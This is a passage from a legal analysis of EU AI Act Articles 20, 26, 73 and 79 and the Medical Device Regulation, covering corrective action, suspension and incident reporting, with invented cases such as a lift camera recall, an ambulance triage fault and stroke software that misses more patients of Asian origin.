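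A provider has the most control over a system it delivers online, but only through the controls it has built. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the United States government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. That was an American export-control order about models, but a provider of a high-risk system can face the same problem. If it can't switch off one function or cut off one group of customers, its only quick remedy is to stop the whole service.

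A provider loses control of a downloadable system once the deployer has a copy, and anyone may pass on copies of open-source software. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), recognises this difficulty and calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given the provider's method of release, "such as open-source releases". The recital concerns only the new ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent, and Article 20 has no similar qualification. But a provider that can't reach every copy can hardly do more than publish a corrected version, remove the old one and warn the deployers it knows of.

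The fault may also lie in a component the provider licensed from someone else, such as a general-purpose model. The provider can add filters or change suppliers, but it can't retrain the model. The amended Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier sets out the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. A provider would do well to include a deadline for the supplier to respond to faults.

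### Whom the provider must tell

Under paragraph 1, the provider must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative (the person in the EU who carries out duties on behalf of a foreign provider). Under paragraph 2, it must inform the competent authorities and any notified body that certified the system. That notice must cover, in particular, the nature of the non-compliance and any corrective action taken.

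A provider may therefore owe two notices about the same fault. The Article 73 report goes to the authorities of the states where the incident occurred, while the Article 20(2) notice goes to the authorities "competent for the high-risk AI system concerned". That wording does not depend on where the harm happened, so a provider that sells in ten countries and has had an incident in one would be safest informing the authorities in all ten.

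Article 20 doesn't require the provider to notify the people whom the system assessed or endangered. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities can order warnings to "end users", but an end user is someone to whom the seller made the product available. An employer who bought a recruitment filter is therefore an end user, but the applicants the filter rejected are not.

### Importers and distributors

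An importer places on the EU market a system that bears the name of a company outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available. There is no importer or distributor when a foreign provider sells access directly to European customers over the internet, so their duties matter mainly for products and resold software.

Under Article 23, an importer must check before sale that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the documentation. If the importer has sufficient reason to believe the system doesn't conform, it must keep the system off the market until the provider has corrected it. If the system presents a risk, the importer must inform the provider, its authorised representative and the authorities.

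Distributors have a wider duty than importers once a system is on sale. Under Article 24(4), a distributor that has reason to believe that a system it supplied doesn't meet the technical requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that the provider, the importer or another responsible company does so. If the system presents a risk, the distributor must immediately inform the authorities and the provider or importer. Article 23 places no equivalent duty on importers for systems already sold, but they must cooperate with authorities to reduce the risks.

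A distributor that repairs a high-risk system itself risks becoming its provider. Under Article 25, this happens if the repair substantially modifies the system, and the distributor then takes on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must hand over documentation and explain the system's known limitations and failure modes. A distributor can usually avoid this by stopping sales and pressing the original provider for a fix.

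### What authorities can order

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires an authority to evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to believe the system presents a risk. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must require the operator, usually the provider, to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or a shorter maximum if sectoral law sets one.

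The recruitment company needed almost eight weeks to find the cause, retrain its model and reassess it. It couldn't have met an order to repair the system within the limit of fifteen working days (three weeks), but it could have met an order to switch it off. For any fault that requires retraining, the limit in effect forces the provider to stop use first and return with a corrected system later.

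Under Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the authority must give the operator at least 10 working days to respond before it issues the order, unless the matter is too urgent. An authority will often need this exception after an incident report, since it has only seven days to take appropriate measures.

The operator must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, not only those in the country whose authority issued the order. If the operator doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system on its national market.

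The measure can then spread to the rest of the Union:

1. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. It must describe the risk and the operator's arguments, and give the reason for the non-compliance.
2. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a practice that Article 5 prohibits.
3. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and every authority must take appropriate restrictive measures on its own market without undue delay.
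4. If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission decides under Article 81. It has six months from the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it finds the measure justified, all member states must take restrictive measures. Otherwise the first state must withdraw its own.

A disputed recall can therefore take half a year to reach the whole Union. In the meantime, a provider that ignores its duty to correct every copy might keep selling the system in other member states.

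Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers more than high-risk systems. The reasons for non-compliance listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* include prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules in Article 50. Authorities can already use the procedure in those cases, but they can't use it to enforce the high-risk requirements until those requirements apply.

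Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, such as the one that underrated calls in dialect. After an evaluation under Article 79, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets the authority set a deadline for this and does not include the limit of 15 working days. The Commission must also review every such measure and decide whether it is justified, even if no member state objects. This check seems reasonable, because the provider has followed the rules and an authority is asking it to do more. However, Article 82 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

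The Omnibus adds a separate procedure for systems that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office sends the company preliminary findings, and may then order it to comply within "a reasonable period". The company can instead offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. According to Recital 33, the AI Office can also use the ordinary corrective measures of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which may be quicker. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

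### Choosing among the four actions

The words "as appropriate" leave the first choice to the provider, and the Act has no scale that matches risks to actions. The nearest equivalent is Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which applies to authorities. They must ensure that a product presenting a serious risk is withdrawn or recalled, if no other effective means would eliminate the risk, or that its sale is prohibited. A risk is serious if its probability and severity call for "rapid intervention", according to *Product presenting a serious risk*, a glossary entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency. A provider that wants its decision to withstand review should apply the same test and be able to explain why any milder action it chooses would be effective.

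Whether a system can stay in use during a repair depends largely on how much harm it would do in the meantime. If a system that screens benefit claims wrongly refuses 3% of 2,000 claims a day, a repair that takes ten working days means 600 more wrongful refusals. Leaving it running is hard to justify if caseworkers could read the claims themselves for those two weeks. If the fault affects one claim a month, the provider can reasonably leave the system running and have caseworkers check the claims most likely to go wrong.

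To fix the system with an update, the provider also has to know the cause of the problem and be able to reach every copy. If it doesn't know the cause, it can't say what an update would repair, so it should stop the affected function until it does. The risk also remains wherever deployers haven't installed the update.

Stopping a system can be dangerous too. Perez notes that anyone can generally stop an escalator safely with a button, whereas operators of a process plant have to shut equipment down in sequence. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but even if a grid controller halts safely, there may be nothing to balance the grid. The provider of such a system should agree on a fallback with deployers before disabling anything.

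Often there is no way to stop a system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical for physical harms and agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. These figures depend on how fully the incident records describe what happened afterwards, and a company may have switched off a system without anyone recording it. They still suggest that a provider should build and test a way to disable its system before the need arises.

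### Showing that a correction worked

Article 20 has no procedure for returning a corrected system to use. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval to do so, unless the change requires a new conformity assessment or an authority has restricted the system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully set out when operation may resume.

To show that a correction works, the provider should first reproduce the original failure on the preserved faulty version, then show that the corrected version handles the same inputs properly. If it can't reproduce the failure, it probably hasn't found the cause. It should then test similar inputs, since the repair may cover only the case that someone noticed. For example, Anthropic regained permission to offer its models after it trained a classifier that blocked the bypass the government had pointed to, but this was little evidence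 that other bypasses would fail.

A provider needs many tests to show that a fault is rare. If a fault occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A provider that has seen no failures in 3,000 realistic trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

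The provider should also count how many deployed copies have the correction, and monitor the relevant indicator for long enough that the old fault would have reappeared if the correction had failed. Checking a correction is harder for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas agents adapt their behaviour as they work. An agent that passes a replay of the original incident may still fail with a different tool or a slightly different task.

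### When a patch is enough

Both of the following cases are invented. In January 2028, a company starts selling colleges a system that ranks applicants for vocational training. The company runs the system on its own servers. An update in February makes the system read a missing exam grade as zero. Two days later, a college notices that applicants with foreign certificates, many of which lack that grade, have dropped to the bottom of its list. None of the 12 colleges using the system has sent out decisions yet.

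The company finds the error in the code, releases a corrected version that afternoon and recalculates the rankings of all 340 affected applicants. It compares each new ranking with the one from the version before the update. It also checks how the update treated other missing fields, and finds and corrects the same error in the field for work experience.

Nobody has lost a place, so there is no serious incident to report under Article 73. But the system failed to meet the accuracy requirements, and it could have shut people out of education because of where they went to school, so both paragraphs of Article 20 apply. The company tells the colleges to discard the old rankings and informs the authorities. It has no reason to withdraw or recall the system, because the cause is known, the correction reached every customer at once, and the company could check every affected record instead of a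 sample.

### When a patch is not enough

In September 2028 a manufacturer outside the EU starts selling lifts in which a camera system controls when the doors can close. By January 2029 an importer and several installation firms have supplied 1,800 of them in Poland, Czechia and Austria. The doors of one lift in a dim hallway in Brno close on an elderly woman in a dark coat, who falls and breaks her hip. The manufacturer reports a serious incident and begins to investigate.

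In tests under the same lighting, the system misses a person in dark clothing in 9 of 100 door closings. The manufacturer retrains it, and the new version misses nobody in 1,000 closings. The risk file allows at most one miss in 100,000 closings, but 1,000 closings without a miss show only that the rate is probably below about one in 330. To support the figure in the file, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 closings without a miss. A third of the lifts also have no network connection, so technicians would have to install the update on those by hand.

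The manufacturer therefore withdraws the lifts that the importer and installers haven't yet sold. In 1,200 lifts that also have a conventional light barrier, it disables the camera system and lets the barrier control the doors. The other 600 have no barrier, so it has the building owners take them out of service. This is a recall under the Act's definition, even though the lifts stay in place. Technicians then fit barriers, starting with buildings where residents can't use the stairs.

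The provider informs the importer, the installers, the building owners, the notified body and the authorities in all three countries. If it had offered only the retrained model, the Czech authority could have found that the lifts still failed the Act's accuracy requirements and ordered a recall within 15 working days. The provider might not be able to fit 600 barriers in that time, but it could take the 600 lifts out of service.

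## What must an organisation using the system do?

In the first of those cases, a college noticed the faulty rankings before the company that made the system did. Deployers often see a fault first because they see each day whom the system affects. Article 26(5) of the AI Act therefore gives deployers of high-risk systems their own duties to monitor, inform and suspend. The wording is the same in the European Commission's *Article 26* and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the Omnibus postponed these duties without changing them. The Commission promises separate guidelines on deployers' obligations in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), but for now the only guidance is a few lines in the draft guidelines on Article 73.

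### Monitoring

The first sentence of Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to pass what they find to the provider. The provider's instructions therefore largely determine what the deployer has to monitor. Under Article 13(3), the instructions must include the expected level of accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. For example, a bank using a credit-scoring system must compare refusal rates across age groups every month if the instructions require it, but can more easily argue that it had no duty to check if they don't mention age.

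### Which duty requires the deployer to stop?

The second and third sentences have different triggers, and only the second mentions suspension.

| | Possible risk | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The deployer has reason to consider that use in accordance with the instructions may result in a risk | The deployer has identified a serious incident |
| Whom to inform | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
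| When to inform | Without undue delay | Immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours |
| Suspend use | Yes | Only if the first trigger is also met |

"Risk" here has the narrower meaning in Article 79(1), roughly a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights greater than is acceptable for the system's purpose. Most serious incidents will meet this condition too, because the deployer needs only a reason to think that the system *may* present a risk. An error by the system that put someone in hospital is reason enough until somebody shows that the danger has passed.

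But some serious incidents don't meet it, such as property damage that endangers nobody, or harm from an error within the provider's documented error rate.

The literal reading, that a serious incident doesn't by itself require a deployer to suspend use, is stronger because the two triggers are worded differently. One could still argue that lawmakers can't have meant a deployer to go on using a system that has just killed someone. The third sentence requires deployers to "also immediately inform" the provider, and "also" might mean that a serious incident is a graver kind of risk, to which suspension already applies. The disagreement will seldom matter in practice, because a deployer that doesn't yet know why somebody died will nearly always have reason to suspect a risk.

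A near miss can also require the deployer to suspend use of the system. The deployer has less choice here than the provider, which can correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system as appropriate.

The deployer's notice also partly fills a gap in the rules for systems that the AI Office supervises. Even when the provider reports only to the AI Office, a deployer in Portugal that is independent of the provider should inform the Portuguese authority, which might otherwise not learn of an incident there.

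### When staff did not follow the instructions

Suppose a school uses exam-monitoring software in a dark room, although the instructions require good lighting, and the software wrongly accuses several students of cheating. As worded, the suspension duty doesn't apply, because the danger did not come from using the software in accordance with the instructions. But Article 26(1) requires the school to follow the instructions, so it must stop using the software in the dark, though it can keep using it in a properly lit room.

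The duty to report a serious incident has no such condition. Even the European Commission's draft on Article 73 would count reasonably foreseeable misuse, and poor lighting in a classroom is easy to foresee. If the harm is serious enough to qualify, the school should report it.

This gives a deployer an awkward incentive to admit that its staff misused a system, because it can then avoid suspending the system, although the admission exposes it to a penalty for the misuse. More often, the deployer won't know at first whether its staff followed the instructions. Until it knows, it should suspend use, because the fault may lie in the system.

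### If the provider does not answer

If the deployer can't reach the provider after a serious incident, Article 73 applies *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes). Under the Commission's draft, a provider would count as unreachable after 24 hours without answering. The draft has an empty bracket where other circumstances were meant to be listed.

Freshfields, a law firm, follows the Commission's draft, under which the provider's obligations pass to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, describes only a duty to notify the market surveillance authority directly. The Commission's reading fits the Act better. The preceding sentence of the Act already requires the deployer to inform the authority, so the reference to Article 73 would add very little if it only repeated that duty.

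On the wider reading, the deployer must meet the Article 73 deadlines, investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It can investigate, assess and correct only what it controls. A bank, for example, can examine its input data, its settings and its staff's decisions, but it can't retrain someone else's model. Its corrective action will usually be to stop using the system.

The deployer's knowledge may also affect the provider's deadline. The words "where applicable, the deployer" in Article 73 probably refer only to a deployer that reports in the provider's place. If so, the 24 hours the deployer spent waiting for an answer still count, which is half of the two days allowed for reporting an infrastructure failure.

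On the stricter view, the deployer's awareness always starts the provider's deadline. This view has most support where somebody has died, because Article 73(4) requires a report as soon as "the provider or the deployer" has established a causal relationship, without the words "where applicable". If that view is right, a deployer that discusses a death internally for eight days before telling the provider leaves it only two days to report. Providers should therefore use their contracts to require prompt notice from deployers.

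### The deployer's evidence

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs that they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short where harm emerges slowly. If a university rejects an applicant in May, the applicant might not learn until the following January that the ranking was faulty.

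Article 26 doesn't expressly require a deployer to stop deleting logs after an incident. Article 73's rule against altering a system before informing the authorities applies to the provider, and covers the deployer only if the deployer can't reach the provider. A careful deployer should still switch off automatic deletion on the day it first suspects a fault.

Logs may also contain less than an investigator needs. Article 12 requires systems to record events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring operation, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Another system's log might omit the version of the model that produced an answer.

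If the provider runs the system online, it probably holds the logs itself and can change the model without the deployer noticing. Article 21 lets authorities obtain the provider's logs on a reasoned request, but it doesn't give deployers that right. A deployer that asks for data can cite Article 20(2), which requires the provider to investigate a risk together with the deployer that reported it, but this duty may not include handing over the logs.

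The deployer should keep its own record of each suspicious case: the time, the input, the output, any version number displayed, what the employee decided, and what happened to the person affected. Before buying the system, it can also negotiate for notice of updates, a way to export logs, and a promise to preserve old versions on request.

Some contracts may forbid customers to disclose faults or test results. Article 26(5) has no exception for such clauses, and a private agreement can't ordinarily release anyone from a duty to inform a public authority. Article 78 still protects the provider's secrets by requiring authorities to respect confidential business information. A secrecy clause matters more for disclosures the Act doesn't require. It could stop a city from warning a neighbouring city that uses the same software, so a buyer should ask for an exception for safety warnings.

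### Police, banks and utilities

Police forces don't have to disclose "sensitive operational data", which Article 3(38) defines as data on criminal investigations and similar work that could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. They still have to report the incident, and nothing in the exception releases them from suspending use, because suspension discloses no data. But a provider might learn that its facial recognition system misidentified someone without receiving the image that caused the error, which would make the fault hard to find.

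Banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with their other financial records. They have the same duties to inform and suspend as other organisations. Their market surveillance authority is normally the financial supervisor, but only for systems directly connected with financial services. A bank would report a faulty credit-scoring system to that supervisor and a faulty recruitment filter to the authority that oversees recruitment systems.

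Utilities already report disruptions under other EU laws. The cybersecurity directive NIS2, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. If a provider has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73(9) of the AI Act limits its reports to infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies that limit to every Annex III system used in infrastructure such as water or electricity supply.

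The draft's reading seems too broad. The utility, which has the NIS2 duties, is usually the deployer, and the firm that sold it the software may have no equivalent duty. The draft's reading would also mean that the two-day deadline for infrastructure failures rarely applied. In any case, Article 26(5) contains no such limit for deployers, so a utility should be prepared to send notices under both NIS2 and the AI Act.

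### Systems that are hard to stop

Article 26(5) has no exception for a deployer that can't safely stop using the system. A hospital that uses software to triage emergency patients can't send them home while it waits for a repair, and a utility that abruptly disconnects a grid controller may cause a blackout.

The deployer must suspend the *use* of the system, which needn't mean switching it off. Hospital staff can ignore the software's ratings and assess patients themselves. A grid operator can transfer control to its engineers in stages. "Without undue delay" applies to the duty to inform, and the sentence sets no deadline for completing the suspension. A court would probably accept a controlled handover that takes several hours, but would be less sympathetic to a deployer that had never planned one.

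Article 27 requires some deployers to make such a plan. Before first use, public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights and set out what they will do if the risks materialise. The requirement excludes critical infrastructure, where a sudden stop can be most dangerous. This leaves utilities to plan on their own initiative or as other laws require.

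Staff also need to know that they are allowed to stop the system. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the stop button. He died ten days later. Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary training and authority. If a system runs at night, someone on the night shift should be able to suspend it without first reaching a manager.

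### When use may resume

The Act does not specify when a suspension ends, who decides or what evidence is enough. The most natural reading is that the deployer may resume using the system once it no longer has reason to consider that use in accordance with the instructions may present a risk.

A correction by the provider, new instructions that exclude the dangerous use, or an investigation that traces the harm to the deployer's own mistake can remove that reason. An email from the provider saying it has fixed the problem isn't enough by itself. The deployer should ask what caused the problem and what tests the provider ran, then try the corrected system on the cases that originally went wrong.

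The deployer doesn't need the authority's approval to resume using the system, unless the authority has restricted it. Sending the authority its evidence first would still be wise, since the deployer has already reported the risk. Meanwhile, the deployer has to pay for whatever replaces the system, and Article 26 doesn't require the provider to share the cost.

### An ambulance control centre in October 2028

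This invented example returns to the system that ranks emergency calls. An ambulance control centre has used it since the spring. The provider runs it online and holds the logs.

On Thursday 5 October, a dispatcher overrides a low rating for a man with chest pain who speaks the local dialect. She tells her supervisor it is the second such case that week. Nobody has come to harm, so there is no known serious incident, but the supervisor saves both calls and starts checking others.

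By 11 a.m. on Friday, he has found that the system underrated 4 of the last 190 urgent calls in dialect, compared with 1 of the last 520 other urgent calls. The dispatchers followed the instructions throughout. The centre now has reason to suspect a risk, so it hides the ratings from its dispatchers. They instead rank calls using a printed protocol, with the help of two extra colleagues, as the centre had planned in its Article 27 assessment. The centre informs the provider and the authority, and stops the automatic deletion of recordings.

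At 5 p.m. the centre learns from a hospital that one of the four callers, a woman who rang on 28 September, died after waiting 50 minutes. Doctors think a faster response would probably have saved her. This is a serious incident. The centre writes to the provider at 5.30 p.m. and to the authority five minutes later, because it has to inform the provider first but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

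The provider's emergency number goes to voicemail. At 5.30 p.m. on Saturday, 24 hours have passed, so under the Commission's draft the centre takes on the provider's Article 73 duties. It sends the authority an incomplete initial report and starts investigating its own part in the delay.

The provider calls back on Monday 9 October and takes over. Its ten days end on 16 October if they run from when the centre became aware of the incident, or on 19 October if they run from when the provider did. The provider already suspects that its system contributed to the death, so it has to report at once and does so that afternoon.

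The centre can't see version numbers, but it can see from its records that all four errors came after 18 September. The provider confirms that it updated the speech recognition that day. It preserves the faulty version, informs the authority and restores the previous version.

The centre then has both versions rate 1,100 archived urgent calls in dialect. The faulty version underrates 22 and the restored version underrates two, which is close to the documented rate of one in 500. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as about one in 175, so the centre decides that a second dispatcher will review every low rating of a call in dialect for the first month. It sends the results to the authority and resumes use on Thursday 26 October. The provider agrees to announce future updates a week in advance and to display the version number beside each rating.

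## What changes when the AI is a medical device?

Software that reads brain scans is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it ranks emergency calls like the system in the last example. Its manufacturer already has to report failures under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. The regulation's term for these duties is "vigilance". When the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to devices in August 2028, manufacturers will still report most failures under device law, but the AI Act will also require reports about fundamental rights.

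### How vigilance works

Under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report every serious incident to the national device authority. According to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2023), a body of member-state representatives, an incident is any malfunction or decline in performance. The term also covers inadequate instructions and mistakes users make because of the device's design. Whether an incident is serious depends on how severe its actual or potential effect on health is.

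Device law covers near misses that the AI Act doesn't, because it also counts harm that could have happened. If software overlooks a bleed in the brain and a radiologist notices it ten minutes later, the manufacturer may have to report the error. But the definition is limited to health, so it excludes discrimination that harms nobody's health.

The manufacturer must usually report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. As under the AI Act, the manufacturer must report immediately once a causal link is reasonably possible. If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it.

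Article 88 requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious, if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. Suppose an AI scan reader's false alarms rise from 4% to 9% of scans. No single false alarm injures anyone, but staff who see too many may start ignoring correct alarms. The manufacturer must set out in advance, in its monitoring plan, how it will detect such an increase and over what period.

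Article 89 requires the manufacturer to investigate serious incidents and take any necessary "field safety corrective action", meaning a step to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with devices already on the market, such as a software update, new instructions or a recall. The manufacturer must report the action to the authorities beforehand, except in urgent cases. It must also report corrective action taken outside the EU if the same device is on sale in the EU, unless the reason for the action applies only abroad.

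The manufacturer must then send users a field safety notice that identifies the device, explains the malfunction "without understating the level of risk" and tells users what to do. The notice also goes into a public database. Article 20 of the AI Act only requires the provider to inform deployers and others in the supply chain, and does not require publication.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 73(10) of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident with a medical device only if it involves an infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights (Article 3(49)(c)). They report it to an authority that the member state has chosen for this purpose, which may be the device authority or a different body.

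The limit in Article 73(10) makes sense only if harm to health is reported to the device authority and the AI Act report covers something else, in practice mostly discrimination or breaches of privacy. Every death caused by a device arguably infringes the right to life, but the limit would be pointless if all such deaths therefore belonged in the AI Act report too.

The limit in Article 73(10) applies only to notifications of serious incidents. It does not remove the provider's separate duty under Article 20(2) to inform the market surveillance authorities when its system presents a risk, including a risk to health. Under Article 74(3), the device authority is normally also the market surveillance authority for AI in devices, which makes the separate duty less important in practice.

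It is less clear whether the limit applies to hospitals. As a deployer, a hospital must inform the authorities of a serious incident under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, whereas device law only requires member states to encourage doctors and patients to report. If Article 73(10) limits only reports under Article 73, a hospital would have to report a death under the AI Act even though the manufacturer would not. The hospital would also be exempt if the limit covers all notifications about these devices, as its broad wording allows.

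Article 73(9), the parallel rule for Annex III uses such as utility software, applies only if the provider has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Article 73(10) has no such condition because it names the device laws directly. The equivalence test can be hard to apply. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system must report major computer failures under financial law, but that is hardly equivalent to reporting discrimination. This makes little practical difference to the bank, which must report discrimination under the AI Act either way. Neither rule covers other regulated products such as lifts and toys, whose providers must report all four harms.

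An AI medical device is high-risk under the AI Act only if device law requires a notified body to assess it, according to MDCG's joint guidance with the AI Board of member-state representatives (MDCG, 2025). This includes most diagnostic software. It excludes many of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, and software that a hospital develops for its own use under the device-law exemption. Article 73 therefore requires no report if, for example, a hospital's own stroke software discriminates.

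The guidance, MDCG 2025-6, treats the two laws as complementary and lets manufacturers combine the documentation for both, but it doesn't explain how to divide incident reports between them. It isn't binding, and the Omnibus has made parts of it out of date. It gives August 2027 as the start date for devices, and it treats each unit sold as a separate product for the transition, contrary to Recital 39 of the Omnibus.

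### Investigating under both laws

The investigation duty in Article 73(6) of the AI Act is almost a copy of Article 89(1) of the Medical Device Regulation, down to the rule against altering the product before informing the authorities. But the AI Act left out most of the surrounding provisions:

| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of the investigation | The authority must monitor it, and may intervene or start its own | Provider must cooperate |
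| What a risk assessment considers | Criteria including severity, recurrence, detectability and the population affected | No criteria |
| Findings | Compulsory final report | No express duty to submit them |
| Urgent correction | May come before the report on the correction | No exception for urgency |

A manufacturer that knows only device law could overlook how the AI Act differs on urgent corrections. Suppose a hospital discovers that an update has stopped the manufacturer's software from detecting bleeds in children. Under device law, the manufacturer can restore the previous version at once and report the correction afterwards. If the fault may also be discriminatory, the AI Act's rule against altering the system applies too, so the manufacturer should send a short notice to both authorities before restoring the previous version. Device law's rule also protects "a sample of the batch",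 which matters for implants and test kits that investigators may destroy by examining them.

### What the Omnibus changed for devices

Manufacturers wanted the Omnibus to let them meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The European Parliament had proposed moving devices from Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply. According to MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, medical devices did not get an exemption, while industrial AI got one after sustained pressure from Germany.

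Devices therefore remain in Section A. Besides delaying the start date, the Omnibus made two changes that affect them. It narrowed the term "safety component", which, according to Recital 7 in EUR-Lex's text, does not include AI that only assists users or makes work more convenient or efficient. A feature that sorts a scanner's image library would thus probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also gave the Commission the power to limit duplicate obligations, but this power doesn't extend to Article 73. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027, according to Paul, Weiss.

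A separate proposal could change much more. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that on 16 December 2025 the Commission published a proposed revision of the device laws that would move devices to Section B. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, still described the revision as forthcoming after the May 2026 political agreement on the Omnibus. It has no effect unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they recently declined to make the same move in the Omnibus.

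If they did adopt it, Article 73 would no longer apply directly to devices, and the fundamental-rights report would no longer be required unless lawmakers had it written into device law, as they did for machinery. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expected a similar transfer for devices, but it was referring to developer requirements in general, not to incident reports.

### Stroke software that misses more patients of one origin

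The following case is invented. In October 2028 a Dutch manufacturer starts selling software that reads scans of the brain's arteries and alerts the stroke team if it finds a blockage. Hospitals in the Netherlands use it, and two in Belgium start using it in February 2029. According to its documentation, the software misses 6% of blockages.

On Monday 5 March 2029, a hospital in Rotterdam tells the manufacturer about a man whose scan produced no alert. A radiologist found the blockage two hours later, but the man died. One miss is consistent with the software's documented miss rate, so the manufacturer can't tell whether the software malfunctioned. Device law requires a report in cases of doubt, so the manufacturer sends an initial report to the Dutch device authority that day. It has nothing to report under Article 73 of the AI Act yet, because there is no sign of discrimination.

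The manufacturer stores the current version of the software and asks the hospitals for the results of every patient with a confirmed blockage. By Wednesday 14 March it has 1,240 cases, and the software missed 85 of them, just under 7%. If the true miss rate were still 6%, chance alone would produce 85 or more misses about one time in nine, so the overall rate is little cause for alarm.

The manufacturer then compares patients by ethnic origin, relying on Article 4a of the AI Act. The software missed 15 of 80 patients of Asian origin (19%), but 70 of the other 1,160 (6%). If the true miss rate were 6% for both groups, 15 or more misses among 80 patients would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Four of the 15, all treated in the Netherlands, have lasting disabilities that faster treatment would probably have reduced.

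The manufacturer might not have found this pattern by following Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, which requires it to compare incidents with the expected rate for the device but not to break them down by population. However, MDCG and the AI Board advise manufacturers to collect data that show which groups a model may underperform for, including over time.

Whether the gap infringes EU law is debatable. The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) covers healthcare and prohibits practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless objectively justified. The manufacturer might say that these blockages are harder to detect in patients of any ethnicity, but that justification is weak if it could have closed the gap with better training data. The manufacturer reports the fault the same day because it affects every hospital that uses the software, even though fifteen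 patients may seem too few for the Commission's draft test of scale.

It also sends hospitals a field safety notice telling them to have a radiologist read every suspected stroke scan immediately, whether or not there is an alert. Because the matter is urgent, it doesn't wait for the authority's comments on the draft.

| Fact | Recipient | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| A man died after a missed blockage | Dutch device authority | 15 March |
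| Four more patients suffered lasting harm | Dutch device authority | 24 March |
| The software misses more patients of Asian origin | Authority chosen under Article 73(10) | Immediately, and by 29 March at the latest |
| Hospitals must read every scan at once | Dutch and Belgian device authorities, and users | Before the action, or without undue delay if urgent |
| Results of the investigation | Dutch device authority | No fixed date |

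The discrimination report would be due within two days if this were a widespread infringement. It probably isn't, because hospitals use the software in only two member states, one of which is the manufacturer's own.

By late April the manufacturer has found the root cause. It trained the model mainly on strokes in which a clot travels from the heart and suddenly blocks an artery. In most of the patients the model missed, the artery had narrowed gradually before it closed, a pattern more common in people of Asian origin.

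The manufacturer adds this finding to two risk files. In the device file, it raises its estimate of how often the software misses gradual blockages and reconsiders whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In the AI Act file, it records the gap in the training data and the resulting discrimination, and adds a test that compares miss rates between ethnic groups. The AI Act lets the manufacturer keep both files in one set of documents, which makes it less likely to correct one and forget the other.

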